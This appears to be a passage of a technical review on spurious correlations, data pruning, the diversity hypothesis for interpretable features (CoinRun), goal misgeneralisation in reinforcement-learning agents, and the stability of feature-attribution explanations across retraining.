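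On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs similar to MultiNLI, filtering kept about a third of the data, and accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. A drop is expected because the filter also removes from the test data the samples that are easy to predict. Networks trained on the filtered data did better on test sets from other sources, which is stronger evidence than the drop in accuracy.

Repeating hard samples and removing easy ones can have the same effect. Suppose the minority samples in Waterbirds were exactly the hard ones. Repeating each of the 240 minority images ten times would raise their share of the training set from 5% to 34.5%, and so would removing nine out of ten majority images. Just Train Twice, which repeats hard samples, and AFLite, which removes easy ones, therefore favour the same samples.

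Mulchandani and Kim's advice differs because their experiments have different hard samples. A lake background makes a waterbird easy to classify, so samples with the spurious feature have a low error and the hard samples are mostly those without it. Glasses in CelebA hardly change how difficult a photograph is to classify, and Mulchandani and Kim found that men with glasses were spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest images. Removing the hardest images in each class then removes the men with glasses who do the most damage, even if nobody knows that glasses are the problem. Repeating the hardest images would strengthen the shortcut.

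| Effect of the spurious feature | The hardest samples | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Common and strong enough to make samples easy (Waterbirds) | Mostly minority samples | Repeat hard samples or remove easy ones |
| Too rare or too weak to affect difficulty (CelebA with glasses) | Samples with and without the feature | Remove the hardest samples of each class |

How often the spurious feature appears does not by itself determine which of these cases applies. Even when half of the men wore glasses, the kind of brief training used in Just Train Twice could not separate the photographs with glasses from those without. But in a version of the CIFAR-10 experiment with a strong line, almost all the images with the line were in the easier half of the data. Someone who knows nothing about the spurious feature cannot tell directly which case applies, and the wrong choice can do a lot of harm.

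### What happens to Waterbirds when the hard samples go

Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, measured that harm by training networks on subsets of ten biased datasets, chosen by several difficulty scores. When they kept the easiest 40% of Waterbirds samples, ranked by early-training error, worst-group accuracy was 30.2%, compared with 58.2% for a random 40% and 74.6% for the hardest 40%. Removing the hardest samples from this dataset would therefore make the network rely more on the shortcut.

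Mulchandani and Kim avoid this by using group labels to remove the hardest samples only from groups where the background matches the bird. All the samples in such a group have the same helpful background, so differences in their error mostly reflect how hard the bird is to recognise. The half-hidden sparrow from the first section is among the hardest samples in the group of landbirds pictured on land, and training on it pushes the network to rely on the forest.

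On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.8% to 90.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 92.5%. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy rose from 65.9% to 75.9%. Mulchandani and Kim call these results state of the art, but they list group DRO at 86.0% on Waterbirds instead of the 91.4% mentioned earlier, and group DRO reached 77.7% on MultiNLI.

Part of the gain on Waterbirds probably comes from balancing the classes rather than from selecting samples by difficulty. Mulchandani and Kim also made the two classes the same size, which meant removing at least 2,569 of the 3,682 landbirds in the training set to match its 1,113 waterbirds. If those 2,569 were all landbirds on land, the share of landbirds pictured on water would rise from 5% to 16.5%, regardless of which of these images were removed.

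Dharmasiri and colleagues separated the effect of difficulty from that of group size by taking the same number of samples from each group in every version of a small training set. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, another image dataset with a built-in spurious feature, choosing the hardest samples in each group gave results similar to or worse than choosing at random. This supports part of Mulchandani and Kim's argument: on these two datasets, hard samples help when they bring in more minority samples, but have no further advantage within a group.

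Their results for CelebA show the opposite. For hair colour, keeping the hardest 40% gave a worst-group accuracy of 38.3%, compared with 79.0% for the easiest 40%. Yet Just Train Twice did well on the same task by repeating hard samples. The way Dharmasiri and colleagues balanced the classes may explain this. Only about 15% of the people in CelebA are blond, so a balanced 40% would include every blond person, and difficulty would determine only which of the others were kept. The hardest of those are probably people with nearly blond hair or wrong labels. Training on many of them could make the network less likely to classify anyone as blond, which would reduce accuracy most for blond men.

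### Pruning to save computing time

Most pruning methods instead try to shrink a dataset without lowering average accuracy, so that training takes less computation. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025) tested how several of these methods affect the accuracy of individual classes in *DRoP*. One method, based on dynamic uncertainty, had the best average accuracy for one network on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. But when it kept 10% of the images, it removed some classes completely.

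All the pruning methods studied left large differences in accuracy between classes, although several left slightly smaller differences than training on the full dataset. These differences are not necessarily due to shortcuts, because some classes are simply harder to classify. But they show that a pruning method can maintain average accuracy by sacrificing accuracy on the hardest part of the data.

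Their own method, DRoP, uses each class's error rate on a validation set to decide how much of that class to keep. If two equally large classes have error rates of 10% and 40%, and the aim is to keep half the data, DRoP keeps 20% of the easier class and 80% of the harder one. It chooses the images within each class at random. Removing half of CIFAR-100 this way raised accuracy on the worst class from 35.8% to 45.4% and lowered average accuracy by less than 6 points. Choosing at random within classes also worked better than picking the hardest images, which agrees with Dharmasiri and colleagues' results for groups. DRoP also improved worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

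### Scoring the bird and the background separately

A single difficulty score mixes the difficulty of the bird with the effect of the background. Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, show when the background dominates. Let α be the share of majority samples, and let βˢ and βᶜ be the strengths of the spurious and the core feature. The condition is

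βˢ(2α − 1) > βᶜ

The spurious feature has to be more than 1.11 times as strong as the core feature when α = 0.95, and more than five times as strong when α = 0.6. If this condition holds, then for some time at the start of training every majority sample has an expected loss below log 2, the loss at a margin of zero, and every minority sample has an expected loss above it. This is true however hard the bird is to recognise. The proof uses an approximation for very wide networks, but in an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, the background also affected the scores long before the bird did.

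This is a problem for any score that rises with the loss, including the early-training error. Fazla and Hashemi therefore train two networks. After each pass over the data, they increase the weight of the samples that are easiest for the biased network, so it learns mainly the spurious feature. The core network then trains with the biased network's log-probabilities added to its own output scores, so it learns what the biased network does not predict. A sample's average loss in the biased network measures how difficult its background is, and its average loss in the core network measures how difficult the bird is.

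To test this, they compared the scores with those of networks trained on the birds alone. For the 100 samples with the hardest birds, the two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918.

Their selection method starts with samples that have a high loss in the biased network, which are mostly minority samples. It fills the remaining places based on how difficult the core feature is. If the selection is large enough, it takes the samples with the easiest core features and leaves out those that Mulchandani and Kim would remove. For small selections, it samples from all levels of difficulty, because easy samples alone would be too similar. The table gives worst-group accuracy after training on 10% of the data. Coloured digits are a version of Colored MNIST. The groups in the last column come from labels that the other methods do not use.

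| Data | Easiest by early error | Random | Hardest by early error | Two separate scores | Random, balanced groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 39.9% | 62.2% | 88.1% | 91.9% | 92.7% |
| Coloured digits | 0.0% | 1.8% | 52.7% | 83.4% | 71.7% |
| MetaShift | 53.5% | 66.0% | 35.2% | 79.4% | 70.1% |
| UrbanCars-B | 35.6% | 51.1% | 28.5% | 84.3% | 84.0% |

MetaShift and UrbanCars-B also have misleading backgrounds, but on these datasets the hardest samples gave worse results than the easiest. The networks trained on the hardest samples also had average accuracy below 60% on both, so they had learned little at all from such small sets of difficult images. The two separate scores did well on all four datasets. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars-B, random selection with balanced groups did about as well, so the benefit there seems to come from finding the minority samples without labels.

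## How diverse must the training data be before features become interpretable?

Fazla and Hashemi want diverse samples to improve accuracy. In 2020, researchers studying a game-playing network proposed that diversity also determines whether people can understand what a network has learned. Under their diversity hypothesis, a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if its training data vary enough at that level, and rarely does otherwise.

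A feature is interpretable if a person can tell what it responds to and how it helps with the task. Training data can be diverse at one level of abstraction and uniform at another, with levels ranging from edges and colours through whole objects to abstractions such as the rules of a game. Suppose every water background in Waterbirds were the same photograph of a lake. The birds would still vary, but the network could detect the lake from a few pixels of one wave. Someone inspecting that feature would have trouble recognising it as "water".

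The researchers argue that interpretable features require diverse data, because people can only recognise a feature that responds to the same kind of thing in many inputs. If there are few distinct inputs, a network can fit them by memorising details, and training does not push it to learn anything more general. They expect diverse data to lead to interpretable features in most cases, because too little diversity is usually what keeps a network from generalising. But diversity can't produce a feature that the task doesn't need. A network that only has to find coins in a game may never develop a cloud feature, however much the clouds vary.

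### A game with a coin at the end

The evidence for the hypothesis comes from CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. In reinforcement learning, a network (the agent) chooses actions, and training makes the actions that lead to reward more likely. A CoinRun agent starts at the far left of a level and must get past saws, moving enemies and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. A program builds each level from a number, so an experimenter can control exactly how many different levels an agent trains on.

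The 2020 agent had five convolutional layers. For every frame of the game it produced a probability for each action and a value, which is roughly its estimate of the chance of finishing the level. To find its features, the researchers calculated how much each activation in the third layer contributed to the value:

contribution = a ⊙ ∫₀¹ ∇F(t·a) dt

Here a is the list of activations, F computes the value from them, ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and t scales the activations from zero up to their actual size. The contributions add up to the value for this frame minus the value with all activations at zero, which is 0.4 if those values are 0.9 and 0.5. The researchers then summarised the layer's 32 channels as a few combined features and named each one after the frames in which it was most active.

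"Understanding RL Vision" found features for coins, saws and enemies moving left, among others. To check whether the agent used these features, the researchers edited its weights to block one at a time. Blocking the saw feature raised the share of levels lost to saws from 0.37% to 12.76%, but hardly changed losses to other obstacles. When they made the saws invisible instead, the original agent lost 32.2% of levels to them. The agent therefore used the saw feature, but it must also have had other ways to detect saws.

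### From 100 levels to 100,000

An agent trained on only 100 levels had features that responded to irrelevant background objects. Its value estimate rose smoothly during a level, as if it had memorised how many steps were left.

To measure this, the researchers varied the number of levels used for training, choosing seven different values and training two agents for each. Two researchers then independently rated eight features of every agent. The table averages the results over each pair of agents, and the last column also averages over the two raters.

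| Training levels | Unseen levels completed | Features rated interpretable, first rater | Features rated interpretable, second rater | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0% | 34% | 6% | 20% |
| 300 | 67.3% | 18% | 8% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74.2% | 13% | 16% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90.1% | 34% | 36% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97.5% | 72% | 64% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 98.8% | 83% | 87% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99.3% | 94% | 74% | 84% |

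Every agent completed more than 99% of its own training levels, so training performance would not have revealed any of this. Most of the increase in interpretability occurred between 1,000 and 10,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues had found overfitting in a similar range with a different network. It was substantial below 4,000 levels and still noticeable at 16,000.

The flat start is harder to explain. Between 100 and 1,000 levels, success on unseen levels rose by 11 points, but the mean rating did not rise. It fell at first, though only because the first rater gave one of the 100-level agents 52.5%. The second rater gave the same agent 8.75%. Without the 52.5% score, the mean at 100 levels would be 9%, and the ratings would rise slowly from the beginning. Perhaps an agent can improve somewhat on new levels with features that still make no sense to people, but a few ratings of six agents aren't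 enough to establish that.

The raters also disagreed about agents with good features. One agent trained on 10,000 levels got 90% from the first rater and 56% from the second. (Yes-or-no ratings of eight features can't produce these scores, so the raters must have used a finer scale.) These disagreements are large, but the overall increase is larger, and both raters found it.

Other flaws could have exaggerated the trend. The raters did not know how many levels an agent had trained on, but they could partly guess it from the smoothness of the value. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear, which made a clear trend more likely to appear. The researchers call their ratings subjective and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

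The ratings also combined whether a feature kept responding to the same objects with whether its effect on the value made sense. A feature that clearly responded to the background would lose marks because the background shouldn't matter. A recognisable lake feature in a Waterbirds network would likewise score poorly, so some of the link between interpretability and generalisation is built into the ratings.

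It is also unclear whether diversity makes features interpretable directly or only by improving generalisation. Cobbe and colleagues kept the number of levels at 500 and still improved results on unseen levels by penalising large weights, covering random rectangles of the image, and making the agent take occasional random actions. If better generalisation makes features more interpretable, these agents should have more interpretable features too. The 2020 experiment changed only the number of levels, so it can't separate the two explanations.

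### Which level of abstraction has to vary?

CoinRun levels vary in where the objects are, but the objects look much the same across levels because the game has only a few pictures of each, and the rules never change. The researchers think this is why they could interpret the third layer, which locates objects, but not the others. Earlier layers seemed to contain memorised colour arrangements, and later ones mixtures of objects that were hard to decipher.

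This fits the hypothesis, but they explained the layers only after looking at them. The network's design also mattered, because they had reduced the number of convolutional layers from twelve to five, which concentrated the object features in one layer instead of spreading them over several.

One attempt to make the CoinRun agent's features interpretable by adding diversity at the lower level failed. A common way to examine a unit is to adjust an image step by step until the unit responds strongly. This often produces recognisable patterns for networks trained on ImageNet, but it produced clouds of colour for the CoinRun agent. The researchers retrained the agent with randomly generated pictures of the objects, and also with noise added to the images, but still got clouds of colour. They suggest that the agent could still complete the game by picking out small groups of pixels. If so, variation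 helps only when it stops this simple solution from working, and the number of distinct images would not show whether that has happened.

### Coins that never move

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 CoinRun levels that all had the coin at the far right, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

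The number of coins an agent collects can hide this failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a paper named after the game, reports that an agent with the usual training got a randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline that chose at random among three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava better.

The agent with the interpretable coin feature also runs past a coin that is not at the end of the level, unless it hits the coin by accident. The researchers had tested the saw and enemy features by blocking them, but not the coin feature. They had labeled that feature using frames in which the coin was always near the end of the level.

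Attribution could not have settled the question either, because each level ends with a long wall as well as the coin. Suppose the value should rise by 2 points when the end comes into view. A network can add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 2 for the wall and none for the coin, and its output will be the same in every training level. The 2020 researchers used a similar example to explain why some of their attributions had unexpected signs.

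Langosco and colleagues compared an agent's value estimates in frames with and without a visible coin to separate the effect of the coin from that of the end of the level. The estimates were much higher near the end, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also made the end wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which an agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and passed through, although its value estimate was highest just before the wall. The part of the agent that estimates value had apparently learned to associate success with the wall, while the part that chooses actions had learned to move right. Even a correct explanation of the value estimate can therefore fail to predict what the agent will do.

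### How much the coin has to move

These agents had trained on as many levels as the agents in the last row of the table, so training on many layouts did not prevent the shortcut. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) drew their training levels from a set of about 100 million, and their agents still ran to the end of the level. These agents earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they must have been hitting it by chance.

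A little variation in the coin's position helped far more. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in testing, and moving it in more levels helped further. Shah, Varma and colleagues instead placed it in the rightmost fifth of each level, at positions spaced 10% of the level's length apart, which leaves about three possible places. After this training, agents could collect coins anywhere in the level.

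The large improvement from 2% is surprising, because the Waterbirds network relied heavily on the background with a 5% minority share. One possible reason is the number of distinct exceptions. Two per cent of 100,000 levels would be 2,000 levels, whereas Waterbirds has only 240 minority images, which a network can memorise. Another possible reason is that an agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, and it can't make up for this by remembering the answer to a particular image.

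Some shortcuts are harder to remove. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner, the agents learned to go to that corner. The experimenters then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged it in steps. The agents improved, but they kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. An agent that heads for the corner first is hardly penalised when the cheese is nearby, unlike an agent that heads for the end of a CoinRun level when the coin is in the middle.

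In another version of the maze, the agents were trained to reach a yellow line in a random place. In testing, they had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. The location varied as much as possible in training, but the goal was always both yellow and a line, so the data didn't determine whether colour or shape defined the goal.

Training data can also lack variation over time. In one game that Shah, Varma and colleagues studied, an agent collects apples while monsters chase it, and it can pick up shields for protection. Monsters are nearly always around in the first 25 steps, so shields are useful. Agents trained on 25-step games kept collecting shields in longer games after the monsters were gone, so they collected fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step games had experienced periods without monsters, and they played almost exactly like agents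 trained on the full 200 steps.

### New combinations of familiar things

None of the coin experiments measured how the features changed as the coin's position varied. In *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020) made such a measurement for image networks that had to name both an object and its viewing angle. They asked whether a network that has learned a Ford Thunderbird only from the front and a Mitsubishi Lancer only from the side can recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

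One of Madan and colleagues' datasets has 15,000 computer-generated street scenes with five car models and five ranges of viewing angle, which makes 25 combinations. They set aside five combinations for testing, with each model and each range of angles appearing exactly once. They varied how many of the other 20 combinations they trained networks on but kept the total number of images the same, so any benefit from more combinations came from diversity rather than quantity.

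As the number of combinations in the training data rose, networks became much better at combinations they had never trained on, but somewhat worse on new images of familiar ones. A test set from the same collection as the training data would therefore have made the less diverse training data look better. The improvement on unseen combinations held for several kinds of network and several datasets, including photographs of toy vehicles.

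To find out what changed inside, Madan and colleagues calculated two scores for each unit in the last convolutional layer. Selectivity compares a unit's average activity for its preferred car, â, with its average activity for all other cars, ā. Invariance measures how little its activity for the preferred car depends on the angle. The specialisation score combines them:

S = (â − ā) / (â + ā)

I = 1 − (highest activity − lowest activity across angles)

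Γ = √(S × I)

For units that respond more to the angle than to the car, the roles of car and angle are reversed. In the following made-up example with three angles, both units have an activity of 0.2 for all the other cars.

| Activity for the preferred car at three angles | Selectivity | Invariance | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

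The first unit could reasonably be named "Thunderbird". The second responds to some view of a Thunderbird, perhaps the radiator grille. A person who saw only the images that activate it most strongly might give it the same name.

Specialisation rose steadily with the number of combinations in training, as did accuracy on new combinations. This is the closest parallel to the CoinRun ratings and, unlike them, doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. However, the activity scores cover all 25 combinations, including those missing from training. A unit that fails to respond to its car at a new angle therefore gets a low invariance score, so the score partly measures the generalisation it is supposed to explain.

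Network architecture also mattered. Madan and colleagues compared a single network that identified both the car and the angle with two separate networks, one for each task. Trained on the same images, the separate networks had more specialised units and did far better on new combinations. Doubling the width of the shared network did not close the gap. The researchers suspect that a shared network has to preserve information about the angle in layers where a network that only recognises cars could discard it.

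### Distinct exceptions or repeated ones?

Methods such as Just Train Twice repeat the minority samples, which increases their number but not their diversity. In *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested how much this limits the benefit of repeating them.

Lee and colleagues used Colored MNIST and a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class usually has its own distortion, such as frost or a change in brightness. Minority samples made up 5% of the images in one version of each dataset and 1% in another. Separately, they set the share of minority samples in each training batch of 256 images to either half or about 1%. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on test images without the bias.

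| Minority share of the dataset | Minority share of each batch | Colored MNIST | Distorted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 83.8% | 47.0% |
| 5% | 1% | 78.0% | 36.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 67.2% | 33.1% |
| 1% | 1% | 49.9% | 24.0% |

Having about five times as many distinct minority samples helped more than training on the same ones about fifty times as often. The difference was 11 points on Colored MNIST and less than 4 on the distorted photographs. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and the 78.0% result varied by several points between them, so the order of the two middle rows is less certain than the benefit of more distinct samples.

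Lee and colleagues attribute the result to memorisation. If none of the few minority samples of a digit is slanted, repeating them won't prepare a network for a slanted digit in an unusual colour. They accurately describe this as an effect of diversity rather than sampling rate, but the more diverse dataset also contains more distinct minority samples. The experiment does not compare 100 similar minority samples with 100 varied ones.

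The majority samples already contain slanted digits, just in the usual colour. Lee and colleagues therefore train one network for the core feature and another for the spurious feature, and then combine the first network's activations for one image with the second network's activations for another. A slanted red seven and an upright green three can in this way provide the activations for a slanted green seven. To keep the core network focused on minority samples, they weight each sample by

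W = L_spurious / (L_spurious + L_core)

where the two losses come from the two networks. A minority sample with losses of 3 and 1 has a weight of 0.75, and a majority sample with losses of 0.1 and 0.4 has a weight of 0.2. Swapping from the start of training did not help, because the networks had not yet separated the two features. With a delayed start, the method did better than the earlier ones they compared it with. They measured accuracy, however, and did not test whether the resulting features were easier for people to interpret.

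### Few direct tests since 2020

Tests of the diversity hypothesis itself seem rare, including in 2025 and 2026. Recent work on diversity mostly tests whether a method finds the right features, not whether people can understand them. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) tests feature selection on artificial data from several environments, in which the correct features are known. Accuracy in selecting them rose from 20% to 100% when a measure of the diversity between environments increased from 0.1 to 0.6. Increasing the number of samples from 200 to 2,000 raised accuracy from 70% to 100%.

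Increasing diversity gave a larger gain than adding samples, but that comparison depends on the starting points. An experiment that begins at 20% has more room to improve than one that begins at 70%, and a sixfold increase in diversity can't be measured on the same scale as a tenfold increase in samples. The results better support the conclusion that diversity and sample count are not interchangeable, since additional samples helped less once diversity was high.

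How the diversity of the training text affects the interpretability of a language model's features appears to be an open question. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number of distinct texts while keeping the amount of training constant, then have people rate the features without knowing which model they came from. Web-scale text is extremely varied, but two patterns in it may still nearly always occur together, like the coin and the wall.

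One example in *Goal Misgeneralization* involves a language model, although it concerns the prompt and not the training data. Shah, Varma and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of arithmetic with unknown quantities. Every example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. It handled problems with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it often asked for the value of 6. The examples varied the numbers and letters, but in all of them a question came before the answer.

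## Do explanations stay the same when the training sample changes?

The CoinRun researchers rated each agent's features separately, so their ratings do not show whether two agents trained on the same number of levels learned the same features. A heat map also describes only one network, and the same training procedure would have produced a somewhat different network from a different sample of photographs.

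### Stability under which change?

Researchers use the word "stability" for several tests, and many of them never retrain the network. One test adds a little noise to an input x, which gives x′, and compares the explanations e(x) and e(x′):

‖e(x) − e(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

A high value means that a small change in the input changed the explanation a lot. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, object that a network may process x and x′ differently even when its answer stays the same. In that case, a good explanation should change too. They therefore also compare the change in the explanation with the change in the network's activations or output scores.

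Another test repeats the explanation method on the same network and input. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate each feature's influence from the network's outputs for altered copies of the input. Both methods usually choose these copies at random, so two runs can rank the features differently.

In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) give a network only the parts of an image that an explanation marks as important, then add a few more parts and check whether its answer stays the same. In one example, the network recognises a loggerhead sea turtle from the marked parts but answers "coral reef" after they add three others.

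An explanation can pass all of these tests and still change after the network is retrained. The literature uses the terms "robustness" and "stability" inconsistently, so *On Minimizing the Impact of Dataset Shifts on Actionable Explanations* (Meyer, Ley and colleagues, 2023) uses "robustness" when the network is fixed and "stability" when it changes.

### Leaving out a fifth of the data

Fel, Vigouroux and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is your Explanation?*, split a dataset into k equal parts, called folds, and train k networks, each leaving out a different fold. Their experiments use k = 5, so each network trains on 80% of the data, and any two networks share three quarters of their training images.

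An image from fold 1 is in the training data of networks 2 to 5 but not of network 1. Fel and colleagues make a heat map of the image for each of the five networks and compare network 1's map with each of the others. They do not compare the maps from networks 2 to 5 with each other, because two networks might produce the same map only because both have memorised the image. They also never compare maps of different images, since the same feature can appear in different places.

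The distance between two maps is 1 − |ρ|, where ρ is the Spearman rank correlation, which compares how the maps order the pixels by importance. The distance is 0 if the orders are the same and 1 if they are unrelated. Because of the absolute value, it is also 0 if the orders are exactly opposite, although that should be rare in practice.

If both networks classify the image correctly, their maps should be similar. If only one does, the maps should differ, because the same evidence should not lead to contradictory answers. Call these matching and conflicting pairs. Fel and colleagues ignore pairs in which both networks are wrong, and define two measures:

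MeGe = 1 / (1 + average distance over the matching pairs)

ReCo = max over γ of [M(γ) + C(γ)] − 1

For a distance threshold γ, M(γ) is the share of the distances up to γ that come from matching pairs, and C(γ) is the share of the distances above γ that come from conflicting pairs. MeGe (mean generalizability) is high if explanations stay similar when an image is removed from the training set. ReCo (relative consistency) is high if a threshold separates matching pairs from conflicting pairs well.

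Suppose the matching pairs have distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the conflicting pairs 0.25, 0.6 and 0.7. The matching pairs average 0.2, so MeGe is 1/1.2 ≈ 0.83. With a threshold of 0.3, three of the four distances at or below the threshold come from matching pairs, and both distances above it come from conflicting pairs. ReCo is therefore 0.75 + 1 − 1 = 0.75, since no other threshold gives a higher value.

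To check the measures, Fel and colleagues damaged the networks by adding noise to 5%, 10% or 30% of their layers, or by training them with the same percentages of labels wrong. MeGe and ReCo fell as the damage increased. A common measure of fidelity, which tests how well a map predicts the effect of removing parts of the image, did not fall. That makes sense, because a map can accurately describe a badly trained network.

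### Which methods and networks did best?

On 50 classes from ImageNet, Fel and colleagues preferred RISE, a method that hides random parts of an image and records how the score changes. It reached a MeGe of 0.66 and a ReCo of 0.59. A map of plain gradients scored 0.40 and 0.20, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.36 and 0.02. (By the formula above, MeGe can't be lower than 0.5 when no distance exceeds 1, so the published scores apparently use a different scale.)

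Two versions of Grad-CAM, which builds its maps from the activations of a late convolutional layer, also did well. RISE and Grad-CAM both produce coarse maps in which neighbouring pixels get similar scores, which may make two maps more likely to match. Fel and colleagues point out that multiplying the scores by the pixel values can also raise MeGe artificially. Black pixels then score zero in every network, whatever the networks have learned.

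They also tested networks with a limit on how fast the output can change. A 1-Lipschitz network satisfies

|f(x₁) − f(x₂)| ≤ |x₁ − x₂|

for every pair of inputs, so a tiny change in the image can't cause a large change in the output. The table gives ReCo on CIFAR-10.

| Explanation method | ResNet-18 | 1-Lipschitz network |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Gradients times input | 0.09 | 0.50 |
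| Integrated gradients | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.24 |
| RISE | 0.52 | 0.84 |

MeGe also rose for every method except Grad-CAM++. SmoothGrad went from one of the worst methods to the best, so a ranking of methods on one kind of network may not hold on another.

All these networks had an accuracy of about 78%, which made the comparison fair. But a ResNet-18 can do much better on CIFAR-10, reaching 89.6% in a later experiment in this section. The results therefore do not show that a 1-Lipschitz network can match a well-trained ordinary one.

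### The same images and a different random start

Networks trained on the same images can also have different explanations. In *Agree to Disagree*, Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2022) kept the training set and architecture fixed and changed only the random seed, the order of the images or the dropout rate (the share of units randomly switched off during training).

To compare two networks a and b, they trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation which network it came from. If the classifier's accuracy is A, the consistency of the two networks is

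1 − 2|A − 0.5|

and Watson and colleagues average this over all pairs. If the classifier can only guess, A is 0.5 and the consistency is 1. If it is always right, the consistency is 0.

| Data | Model | Explanation method | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | DenseNet-121 | SHAP | 33% |
| Chest X-rays | DenseNet-121 | Integrated gradients | 17% |
| Chest X-rays | Three DenseNet-121s voting | SHAP | 34% |
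| Handwritten digits | Fully connected network | SHAP | 7% |
| Handwritten digits | ResNet-18 | SHAP | 0% |
| Handwritten digits | Support vector machine | SHAP | 94% |

The X-ray networks had to detect fluid in the lungs. A consistency of 33% means the classifier identified the right network about 83% of the time.

This test is strict because even a tiny difference can count. If one network always gave a slightly higher score to a single corner pixel, the classifier could separate the two networks perfectly, even though a doctor would see no difference between their maps. A consistency near zero therefore doesn't show that two networks use different parts of the image. Watson and colleagues do, however, show X-rays in which the maps differ visibly in the lungs, heart and background. They suspect that each network learned different spurious correlations. The background differences fit that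 suspicion, but Watson and colleagues did not change the background to see whether the diagnosis depended on it.

The result for the support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, is less surprising than it looks, because its training problem has essentially one best solution and the order of the images should hardly matter. A different sample could still change that solution, but the experiment didn't test this.

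### Shifted data and the reasons for a loan decision

Meyer and colleagues use the example of a loan application to explain why people affected by a decision need stable explanations. A bank's model rejects the application, and the main reason in the explanation is the applicant's low salary. The applicant finds a better-paid job, but the bank has meanwhile retrained the model on newer data, and now the credit score matters most.

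They derive a limit on how far a network's weights move when it continues training on shifted data:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ ≤ √(L · D / γ) + C

θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights before and after. D is the distance between the datasets, which they calculate by pairing each old sample with a new one so that the total distance is as small as possible. L measures how strongly the original network reacts to changes in its input, γ is the strength of weight decay, and C is a small constant. Ten times as much weight decay makes the square root about three times smaller.

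How much the gradients then change depends on how far the weights moved and how sensitive the gradients are to the weights. For a network with one hidden layer, Meyer and colleagues show that the upper limit on this sensitivity grows with the size of the weights and the curvature of the activation function between the layers. Softplus, a rounded version of the ReLU function, has less curvature because it lacks ReLU's sharp corner at zero. The upper limit suggests that smaller weights and less curvature should help, but it does not predict how much a particular explanation will change.

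Meyer and colleagues tested this on three tabular datasets, using small networks with five layers of 50 units. For life expectancy, they compared networks trained on data from before 2012 with networks trained on all years. For the loan and income data, they added noise to the training samples. Both networks in each pair started from the same weights, so the random start could not explain the differences. The first percentage in each cell is the average share of the top three features that stayed in the top three with the same sign after retraining. The second is the share of cases in which all three features did so.

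| Explanation method | Life expectancy (18 features) | Loans (23 features) | Income (6 features) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradients | 63% / 18% | 51% / 7% | 87% / 62% |
| SmoothGrad | 94% / 91% | 94% / 90% | 98% / 96% |
| LIME | 69% / 27% | 63% / 18% | 95% / 86% |
| SHAP | 58% / 13% | 64% / 19% | 88% / 65% |

The income figures are less impressive than they look, because two random sets of three features drawn from six share half their features on average, compared with 13% when the sets are drawn from 23.

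On the life-expectancy data, the average change in the gradients after retraining from scratch was 0.295 without weight decay, 0.150 with a weight decay of 0.001 and 0.003 with a weight decay of 0.01. Some of this drop may only reflect smaller gradients, since weight decay shrinks the weights, which usually shrinks the gradients too. But the top five features in the loan data also became more stable, and shrinking all the gradients equally would not cause this, because it would leave the ranking of the features unchanged. Replacing ReLU with softplus lowered the change from 0.150 to between 0.076 and 0.102, depending on how rounded the softplus function was.

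SmoothGrad was the most stable method here but among the least stable in Fel and colleagues' test on ImageNet, so neither study shows that it is stable in general. Averaging over noisy copies of the input may stabilize explanations more when the input is a list of 23 numbers than when it is a photograph with tens of thousands of pixels. The shared starting weights may also have helped, although all four methods had that advantage.

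### When two features carry the same information

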